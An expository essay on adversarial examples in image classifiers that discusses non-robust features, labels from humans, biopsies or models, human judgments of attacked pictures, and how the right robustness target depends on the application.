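$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

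The first term is the ordinary usefulness. In the second, $\|a\|_*$ is how far an attacker can move the sum per unit of budget, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is how much the sum typically varies between photographs. A feature is fragile if an attacker can easily move it further than it usually varies between photographs.

Goh applied this to trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, using a standard set of patterns from coarse to fine. The finer patterns were less useful and less robust, and no single pattern was both very useful and fragile. He got such features by adding many weak, fragile patterns together.

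Some invented numbers show how this works. Take 100 features, each with a usefulness of only 0.1 and with unrelated errors. Their sum, rescaled to variance one, has a usefulness of

$$\frac{100\times0.1}{\sqrt{100\times0.99+10^2}}\approx0.71 .$$

An animal's coat might leave a hundred slight regularities in a picture. A person who examined any one of them would find nothing worth noticing, but a network can add them up. If an attacker can shift each regularity by 0.2 in the harmful direction, the sum's usefulness falls to about −0.71.

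Goh's other example is a robust feature mixed with a useless, easily altered one. Engstrom and colleagues explain that such mixtures can't account for the fixed-rule result, because the attack would flip only the useless part, and a new network would learn to associate the predictive part with the wrong class.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many hidden patterns are small pieces of things people recognise. They have in mind examples like the texture of a dog's nose, which is tiny and means little when seen alone but belongs to the same dog as the visible outline. They call such patterns *entangled* with robust features, and contrast them with dataset artefacts that have no connection to what people see.

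They tested this by training networks on relabelled adversarial examples and then having them classify a new set of pictures. They made each picture by adjusting an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original photograph. The picture should then contain only features that this robust network uses. If a network that has learned only hidden patterns can classify these pictures, those patterns must overlap with the features the robust network uses.

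| Training labels | CIFAR-10, ordinary test pictures | CIFAR-10, special pictures | ImageNet-9, special pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Fixed-rule targets | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% |

The ranges cover four robust networks trained against attacks of different strengths. The fixed-rule row matters most because leaked traces of visible features should push its accuracy below chance. Springer and colleagues therefore treat these numbers as a lower bound. But on CIFAR-10 the margin over chance is small, between 1.1 and 4.3 percentage points. The result for ImageNet-9, a small version of ImageNet with nine animal classes, is more convincing.

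The test also assumes that the special pictures contain only robust features, and later work casts doubt on that. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures made in much the same way. One network was 15.71% accurate under the usual attack, but only 3.65% accurate under a more thorough combination of attacks. If the pictures had contained only robust features, the network should have done much better. Some of the overlap that Springer and colleagues measured could therefore be between two sets of fragile patterns.

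If they are right about entanglement, used and unused features are also harder to separate. An annotator might use the dog's nose as a whole but ignore its grain. The grain would then be a real sign of the dog that never affects a label, even though it is part of the nose, which does.

### Does a real sign have to work for every learning method?

Li and colleagues argue that non-robust features aren't truly useful, because networks trained in other ways get little from them. They built pictures that should contain only robust or only non-robust features, as judged by a network trained on labels. They then trained networks on these pictures with three self-supervised methods, which don't use labels. One method matches distorted copies of the same picture, another fills in missing patches, and the third removes added noise. They trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and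 tested it on ordinary photographs. The table gives the classifier's accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy reached when the same method was trained on ordinary pictures.

| Learning method | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on labels | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Matching distorted copies | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
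| Filling in patches | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Removing noise | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

The drop is large and appears with all three methods. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks that had learned in different ways, even networks with the same design. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that belong to one way of learning, and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern planted in training pictures to make a network associate it with a class.

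This is good evidence that robust features are more widely useful, but it doesn't seem to show that the others are "not real". Whether a scale texture is a sign of a lizard's species depends on lizards and cameras, not on how someone trains a network. A method that fills in missing patches may discard a good sign if it is a faint detail that contributes almost nothing to the penalty for a badly filled patch. The comparison with a backdoor also fails in an important respect. A planted pattern predicts the class only in pictures where someone planted it, whereas the networks trained on labels reached 91.4% of their normal CIFAR-10 accuracy on unaltered photographs.

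In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner offers a more useful middle category, the artefact. He asks whether the features that networks find are proper objects of scientific study or artefacts of how the networks process data. An artefact in this sense can still be informative. For example, the pitch of a siren drops as an ambulance passes, although the siren has not changed. The drop comes from the ambulance's motion relative to the listener, and someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the ambulance's speed.

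A pattern shaped by the camera, the image compression or the network's own filters could also be informative about the object. To rely on it safely, one would need to know what produces it and when that process changes. Knowing whether people see the pattern isn't enough to establish either.

### Labels from a test or a record

Medical images often come with labels that no viewer supplied. Arjovsky and colleagues, for example, pair an X-ray with a biopsy result from the same patient. The tumour affects both the X-ray and the tissue sample that a pathologist examines, but editing the X-ray file would not change the biopsy. The human labelling function plays no part in this label, so a radiologist's failure to see a pattern in the X-ray is no evidence that the pattern is misleading.

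Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, though eye specialists had not thought that such photographs revealed it. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that, given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, they rank the two correctly 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also predicted age with an average error of about 3.3 years. Maps of the regions that influenced the predictions highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, which suggests that at least part of the signal is anatomical, though such maps don't show what about a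 vessel matters.

Recorded race is a harder case. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including on data from other hospitals. Obvious explanations predicted race poorly, with an AUC of 0.55 for body-mass index alone and 0.61 for the pattern of diseases. The networks kept much of their accuracy when the researchers filtered out coarse or fine detail, even in images so degraded that people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

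Race is a social category, and the label records how patients described themselves, so the predictions do not show that the networks found race in the body. William Lotter found in *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays* (2024) that technical settings for taking and processing the images influence these predictions. Some of the signal may therefore reflect how hospitals image different groups of patients.

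An invented example shows why this distinction matters. Two clinics X-ray equal numbers of patients. A disease is present in 40% of patients at the first clinic and 10% at the second, and the first clinic's scanner leaves a faint grid that nobody can see. Then

$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{grid})=0.4,\qquad P(\text{disease}\mid\text{no grid})=0.1 .$$

The grid is real evidence about a patient, although no radiologist uses it. Within one clinic it carries no information, because either all of the images have it or none do. Moving a patient to the other scanner would remove the grid but not the disease. A faint tissue texture that the disease produces would still distinguish sick patients from healthy ones within each clinic. People can't see either pattern, and both predict the biopsy, but only the texture is an effect of the disease. Researchers can tell them apart by changing the scanner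 or comparing patients within a clinic, but not by asking radiologists.

### What is an attack when nobody can read the image?

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, show a photograph of a benign mole that a network calls malignant after someone adds a little noise. They warn that people in health care may have financial reasons to make such changes, such as getting a treatment approved. A doctor can see that the altered picture still shows the same mole. But an adversarial example is usually defined as an altered image to which people would still give the original label. This definition isn't useful when the task is to identify a person's sex from a retinal photograph, because if people can only guess the label, they will guess just as badly after the attack.

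If we repaired the definition of an adversarial example by using the measured fact as the standard, it would be far too broad. Editing a photograph can't change the patient's sex, so the correct answer would stay the same even if an attacker replaced the whole photograph with one of a patient of the opposite sex. A network that classified the new photograph correctly would then be wrong about the first patient, and we would have to count that as an adversarial example.

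We need to separate being wrong about the patient from misreading the image. Suppose we had an ideal reader, a program that knew exactly how every pattern in unaltered images relates to the disease:

| What the attacker does | Is a network that changes its answer wrong about the patient? | Would the ideal reader be misled too? |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps in another patient's image | Yes | Yes |
| Replaces the faint texture that the disease produces | Yes | Yes, if it has no better evidence |
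| Exploits a blind spot that predicts nothing | Yes | No |

In the first two rows, the network has learned a feature that does indicate what the object is, and the attacker has faked that feature. In the last row, the evidence is intact, and the error is in how the network processes it. Both kinds of attack could change an image by the same amount, and a person would see no difference between the results.

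Even the ideal reader knows only how patterns relate to disease in images that scanners produce. An attacker's image may contain a combination of patterns that no scanner would produce. There may then be no fact about how likely the disease is given that image, unless we also say how likely an attacker is to have made it.

With photographs of cats, researchers limit how much an image can visibly change so that the human label, and therefore the correct answer, stays the same. A biopsy result stays correct however much the image changes, so the limit's only purpose there is to describe an attacker who wants to avoid getting caught.

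### Labels that a model wrote

A network can also replace the human annotator. Suppose researchers use a network $f$ to label or caption pictures and then train new networks on the results. The recorded label of picture $x$ is now $f(x)$. If changing a feature alone changes the network's output, it also changes the label, so the feature is label-changing by the definition used for human annotators. For example, if small perturbations to a fine texture flip the output, that texture is a cause of the label.

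Recall the pictures of cats and dogs in which texture matches shape 95% of the time. People labelled them by shape, but a network that read shapes poorly did best by always following the texture. If that network writes the labels, the two features exchange places:

| Feature | When people write the labels | When the network writes the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Label-changing | Screened off |
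| Fine texture | Screened off | Label-changing |

If we give a picture of a cat a dog's texture, the labelling network labels it "dog", so "dog" is the correct answer by this dataset's standard. A new network that classifies the picture as "cat" by its shape would then be wrong, and so would every person who calls it a cat.

The features that cause such labels needn't reveal anything about the object. In another of Wallace's experiments, a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on these pictures and labels, classified 91.04% of MNIST's test digits correctly. The labels were false of the clothes and depended entirely on which patterns the first network responded to, but the second network learned enough of those patterns to classify digits without having trained on any.

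This is the nearest thing to direct evidence that a network trained on model-written labels learns the labelling model's features, but it doesn't separate robust from non-robust features. The second network may have learned about strokes and curves that anyone can see, just as the network trained on CIFAR-10 mistakes may have learned to associate frogs with green. A labelling network's non-robust features are label-changing by definition. We can only infer that new networks trained on its labels pick up more of those features than they would from human labels, because these experiments did not test it. A direct test would have people and a network label the same pictures, train a new network on each set of labels, and compare how often attacks on the labelling network fool the two new ones. Nakkiran's results suggest that blind spots would transfer poorly, because his new networks learned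 little from perturbations that fooled only one network.

Asking people to check a network's labels would not necessarily remove the effect. A checker will correct a picture of a cat labelled "dog". But if a faint texture determines whether the network suggests "laptop" or "notebook", and the checker would accept either name, the texture also determines which one the dataset records. The network's suggestion then influences the label as the search word did in ImageNet, except that the search word existed before anyone saw the picture, whereas the network produced its word from the pixels. The texture has therefore become a cause of the label, even though the person who approved the label never noticed the texture.

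## What should a robust classifier be trained and tested to do?

In a standard robustness test, researchers alter a picture to fool a classifier and count the classifier as wrong if it no longer gives the original picture's annotated label. They assume that people would still give the altered picture that label. If the classifier's job is to predict what people would call a picture, researchers can instead show people the altered picture and take their answer as the correct label.

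### Robustness as agreement with people

Let $f$ be the classifier, $h$ the human labelling function and $y$ the annotated label of picture $x$. The usual *robust error* is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\ne y\}\Big].$$

The bold $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The formula therefore gives the share of pictures for which some change within the budget makes the classifier abandon the original label. If the target is the human labelling function, the error becomes

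$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\ne h(x+\delta)\}\Big],$$

where the attacker may use only changes that leave people able to name some class. If the annotated labels are what people would say, the two errors are equal as long as no allowed change alters people's answers.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied changes that alter people's answers. In the familiar kind of attack, which they call a *sensitivity* adversarial example, the network changes its answer and people don't. In an *invariance* adversarial example, people change their answer but the network keeps the original label, which the usual test counts as a success.

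A better choice of budget can't fully solve this. Tramèr and colleagues made two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch, each with an $\ell_2$ size of 19. One replaced the bird with a pineapple, and the other added random noise too faint to see. A network insensitive to every change of that size would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch. To avoid such cases, a measure of distance would have to place every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could classify a new picture perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

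### Changes that robust networks ignore

Tramèr and colleagues made invariance adversarial examples from MNIST's handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program slightly shifted and rotated digits of other classes, found the closest one, and altered the original towards it within a set limit on the size of the change. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced that limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on the same new label.

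| Allowed change | Successful, made by the program | Successful, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 on every pixel | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 on every pixel | 37% | 88% |
| Any change to a few pixels (about 25) | 55% | Not reported |

They then checked how often several networks gave the new label that people had agreed on. The table shows results for an ordinary network and two robust ones, including a defence named Binary-ABS.

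| Network | Few pixels | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every robust network tested agreed with people less often than the ordinary one did. The percentages come from small numbers of digits, because only successful changes count, but the difference appears for all three kinds of change. Some of the changes were also larger than a defence was designed to withstand. For example, the adversarially trained network had trained only against changes of up to 0.3.

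That excuse doesn't apply to a network with a mathematical guarantee at 0.4. Its designers had proved that, for at least 87% of MNIST's test digits, it would still give the original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People had changed their answers for 37% of the first set and 88% of the second, so a classifier that always gave the original label would have agreed with them almost exactly as often. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as correct even when people now see a different digit.

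A budget of 0.4 is large, letting each pixel move by 102 of the 255 brightness steps. Researchers tolerate this on MNIST because its digits are almost entirely black and white. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 8 steps can change what people see in a colour photograph, though Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25 steps reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

A network can predict labels well while ignoring changes that matter to people. Tramèr and colleagues explain how with an artificial task, which I simplify to two features. People label each picture by $x_1$, which is 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. $x_2$ is 1 or −1 and has no effect on people, but its sign matches their label in 95% of the collected pictures. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.6. This is enough to reverse the sign of $x_1$, and therefore people's label, but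 not the sign of $x_2$.

| Classifier follows | Accuracy under attack in the usual test | Agreement with people after the attacker reverses $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, as people do | 0% | 100% |
| $x_2$ | 95% | 5% |

A classifier that always gives the label people would give gets the worst possible score in the usual test. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as a real feature that resembles $x_2$. It helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4, but people presumably don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. Features that don't affect human labels can therefore be robust, and adversarial training removes only the fragile ones.

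Tramèr and colleagues tried to discourage networks from using such features by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

### How people score on an attack benchmark

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether the usual small budget for colour photographs is safe. They trained a network that correctly classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10's test pictures, a record at the time, under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with a budget of 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a commercial AI model, then labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that the network got wrong and rated their confidence as high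 or low. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions.

If people would have been right about all 7,371 pictures on which the network was right, their average score on the whole benchmark would be 90.46%. (GPT-4's would be 85.31%.) People must therefore have given the original label for about

$$\frac{9{,}046-7{,}371}{2{,}629}\approx 64\%$$

of the pictures that fooled the network. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as *valid* if two of the four judges gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 pictures were invalid, or about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same wrong guess as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

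| Pictures counted | Network | People (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| The 9,273 valid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid pictures is an improvement, but it doesn't fully meet the human standard. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer to most people, "deer" becomes the correct answer, and a network that gives it should get credit. About 284 pictures were of this kind. If we count them as correct and leave out only the unclear ones, the network scores $7{,}655/9{,}557$, or about 80.1%.

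The estimated human ceiling of 90.46% is too uncertain to justify two decimal places. All three people tested belonged to the research team, and they made mistakes that had nothing to do with the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that scores on the altered pictures were 25% lower than on the unaltered ones, which implies that people got more than a tenth of the unaltered pictures wrong. These errors account for roughly a third of the gap between 90.46% and 100%. The estimate could also be too high, because nobody checked the 7,371 altered pictures that the network got "right", and some of them may have changed class for people.

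Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They took the match with the human score as support for both estimates. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

The record has hardly changed since. In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard still ranked their network first, at 73.71%. A modified version, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification, so it ranked second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) cites the 75.28% and describes MeanSparse as the most robust network, without mentioning the lower figure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), like RobustBench, ranks the 2024 network first.

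### Asking people the right question

Some attacks that count as successful may show that a network classifies images as people do. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture at which the audience was shown attacked pictures with a short list of classes and agreed with the attacker's target label. The experiments on guessing networks' answers showed that a short list makes such agreement easier, but the same list would also have let people choose the original class if they still saw it.

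Researchers can easily check this for other attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified images overlaid with geometric masks, choosing among ten classes with no time limit. They were more than 93% accurate at every level of difficulty, which is good evidence that the original labels still applied. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a general framework for having people evaluate "unrestricted" attacks, where a pixel budget can't replace human judgment.

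*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which people looked at bird photographs with changes of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 brightness steps and said whether someone had altered each one. Their answers help show how noticeable an attack is, but not whether the label still applies.

### More robust networks are not necessarily more human

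High scores within a pixel budget are weak evidence of how a classifier will handle pictures outside it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four of the most robust ImageNet networks and made pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. They adjusted the inputs to a picture-generating network until one classifier answered, say, "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then each saw 168 of the 1,008 pictures, chose between the two classes and rated their confidence, so ten people judged each picture.

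Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people agreed on.

The average agreement over the four networks had to be about 50% whatever people chose, because each picture tests two networks against each other and a person's choice can match only one of them. The finding is that no network stood out. When Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers who saw pictures as one of the networks did, that network matched their choices at least 85.5% of the time.

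Their test of 17 other robust networks is more informative because those networks were not used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robustness scores did not agree with people more often. The gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs, because the pictures came from a search for disagreements between robust networks. But an attacker also searches for unusual pictures, and a network that agrees with people only on typical ones has not learned the human labelling function.

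### Training on the spread of people's answers

Most datasets record one label per picture, even if annotators disagreed. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, about 51 for each. Workers chose one of the ten classes with no time limit. The resulting dataset, CIFAR10H, gives the share of people who chose each class for each picture, and the researchers trained classifiers to predict these shares.

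The penalty for a network that gives class $c$ the probability $q_c$, when a share $p_c$ of people chose it, is the *cross-entropy*

$$-\sum_c p_c\log q_c .$$

Suppose 60% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 gets a penalty of 1.85, and one that gives it 0.60 gets a penalty of 0.67. If the dataset recorded only "cat", the penalties would be 0.01 and 0.51, and training would favor the near-certain answer even though people disagree about the picture.

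Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on these shares and compared them with networks trained on single labels. Training on the shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on pictures that fit their labels less closely, such as zebras labelled "horse". The networks trained on the shares were also much less confident when they were wrong.

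Peterson and colleagues report that these networks resisted attacks significantly better, too. It is unclear how much of that gain would survive a strong attack such as AutoAttack, which appeared a year after their paper. RobustBench doesn't list their networks, but it lists four other defences from 2019 and 2020 that are at least 89% accurate on ordinary pictures and less than 2% accurate under AutoAttack.

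The gain may also be modest. When a picture is clear, nearly everyone gives the same answer, so the shares of people giving each answer contain hardly more information than a single label. A network that recognizes shapes poorly would still do best by relying on a texture that usually matches them.

### Training on where people look

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used another part of the human response, the regions of a picture that people rely on. They compared 84 networks with three datasets of human strategies and found that the more accurate networks matched people less well. They then developed the "neural harmonizer", a training method that brought networks' strategies closer to people's and made the networks more accurate. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same trade-off between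 accuracy and matching human strategies. Neither accuracy nor a match with human strategies measures resistance to attack.

A map of important regions should help a network ignore the white background in the laptop example. It should help less with the texture of a cat's fur, because the texture and the shape occupy the same pixels. A network could rely on exactly the regions people look at and still use a pattern there that people ignore.

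*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* applies a related idea to adversarial training and claims gains in both ordinary and robust accuracy. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what pictures of each class look like, as well as which label each picture gets. They cite evidence from MNIST and CIFAR-10 that such classifiers predict people's answers better, but nobody has shown that the approach works for robust classifiers on ImageNet.

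The most direct method is still to ask people about altered pictures and train on their answers, as Chalupka and colleagues did with digits. Peterson and colleagues paid each worker $1.50 for 200 judgments, so ten judgments of each of 10,000 attacked pictures would cost about $750 at that rate, before any website fees. But each newly trained network has new weaknesses, so researchers would have to repeat the process many times.

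### Should a classifier copy people's mistakes?

A perfect copy of the human labelling function would share people's errors, such as the wrong names that ImageNet's workers accepted for many wild animals. It would also change its answer whenever an attacker altered an image in a way that fools people. Neither counts as a failure under the human standard, but a user who wanted to know which animal was in the photograph would consider both failures.

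Such a user needs a different target, though not always the object class. For example, a website that screens uploaded photographs to spare visitors from upsetting pictures should be concerned with what visitors will see, so it can keep a picture that no longer looks like a wound to anyone. A website that wants to stop people from selling guns still needs to detect a gun that the seller has disguised in the photograph, and a feature that people overlook may be the best remaining evidence.

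People also disagree about some pictures, which makes "the human label" ambiguous. One solution is to count an answer as wrong only if few people would give it, say fewer than one in ten. A network could then call a borderline mark a 3 or a 5 without penalty, and a small attack that switched its answer between the two would not count as a failure. Someone has to choose the threshold, but this is more reasonable than the usual test, which accepts only the single recorded label.

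Different groups may also see the same picture differently. Reznik and colleagues recruited only US residents with English as their first language. If a product has users elsewhere, the judges should be similar to those users and view the pictures under the same conditions as they will.

### Choosing the target for each use

| Use | What the classifier should predict | Correct answer after an attack | Predictive features that people don't use |
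|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging photographs for search | What people would call the picture | What people say on seeing the altered picture | Keep them if attacks are rare |
| Avoiding obstacles while driving | What is on the road | What is on the road | Let them add a warning but not cancel one |
| Diagnosis | The result of a later test, such as a biopsy | That patient's test result | Keep them if the disease produces them |

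**Photo tagging.** Someone who searches for "cat" wants pictures that people would call cats. A screened-off texture can still help a network guess the right tag. In the cat-and-dog example, following the texture gave 93.2% agreement with annotators (6.8% after an attack), compared with 88.4% for following the network's own reading of the shape. If attackers alter a share $a$ of the pictures and can't change the shape, following the texture is better as long as

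$$0.932-0.864\,a>0.884,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a<0.056 .$$

A private photo album probably has far fewer attacked pictures than one in eighteen. A site that spammers target may have more.

Making real networks robust lowers their accuracy by a similar amount. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones of similar design and found that the robust ones were less accurate on unattacked pictures, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet with 4/255. These averages include old and weak defences, and about half of the comparisons used a related design because no figure for the exact one was available. The best robust networks lose less. The one that leads RobustBench is 93.68% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network on the same list, but it is larger, and its designers trained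 it on an additional 300 million synthetic pictures. The loss also doesn't reflect only how much fragile features contribute to accuracy, since adversarial training changes much else about a network.

A self-driving car should stop for a pedestrian even if no annotator could find her in the camera image. Suppose a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The car should then brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above about 0.001. If a faint pattern raises that probability from 0.0005 to 0.02, the car should brake, even if people can't see the pattern.

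An attacker could add the pattern to an empty road and cause a needless stop. If she removes it from a scene with a pedestrian, the car does no worse than if it had never used the pattern. The greater danger is that the car treats the absence of a faint pattern as proof that a clearly visible person isn't there. A sensible design would therefore let fragile features raise an alarm but not overrule visible evidence. This argument holds only if needless stops are fairly safe, which they are not on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

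Part of the driving task does require the human labelling function. Peterson and colleagues suggest that predicting people's errors could help a driverless car anticipate what nearby drivers will do. If a sign is so dirty that most drivers misread it, the car should obey the actual sign but expect other drivers to follow their misreading.

**Diagnosis.** If the target is a biopsy result, researchers should test robustness using biopsy results as the correct labels, not radiologists' opinions. The classifier should ignore a pattern that comes from the scanner and use one that the disease produces, as in the example of the two clinics. An attacker who can edit the image file can fake either kind of pattern equally easily, and no rule about which features to use will prevent this. A hospital can prevent some of these attacks by checking that the file is the one the scanner produced.
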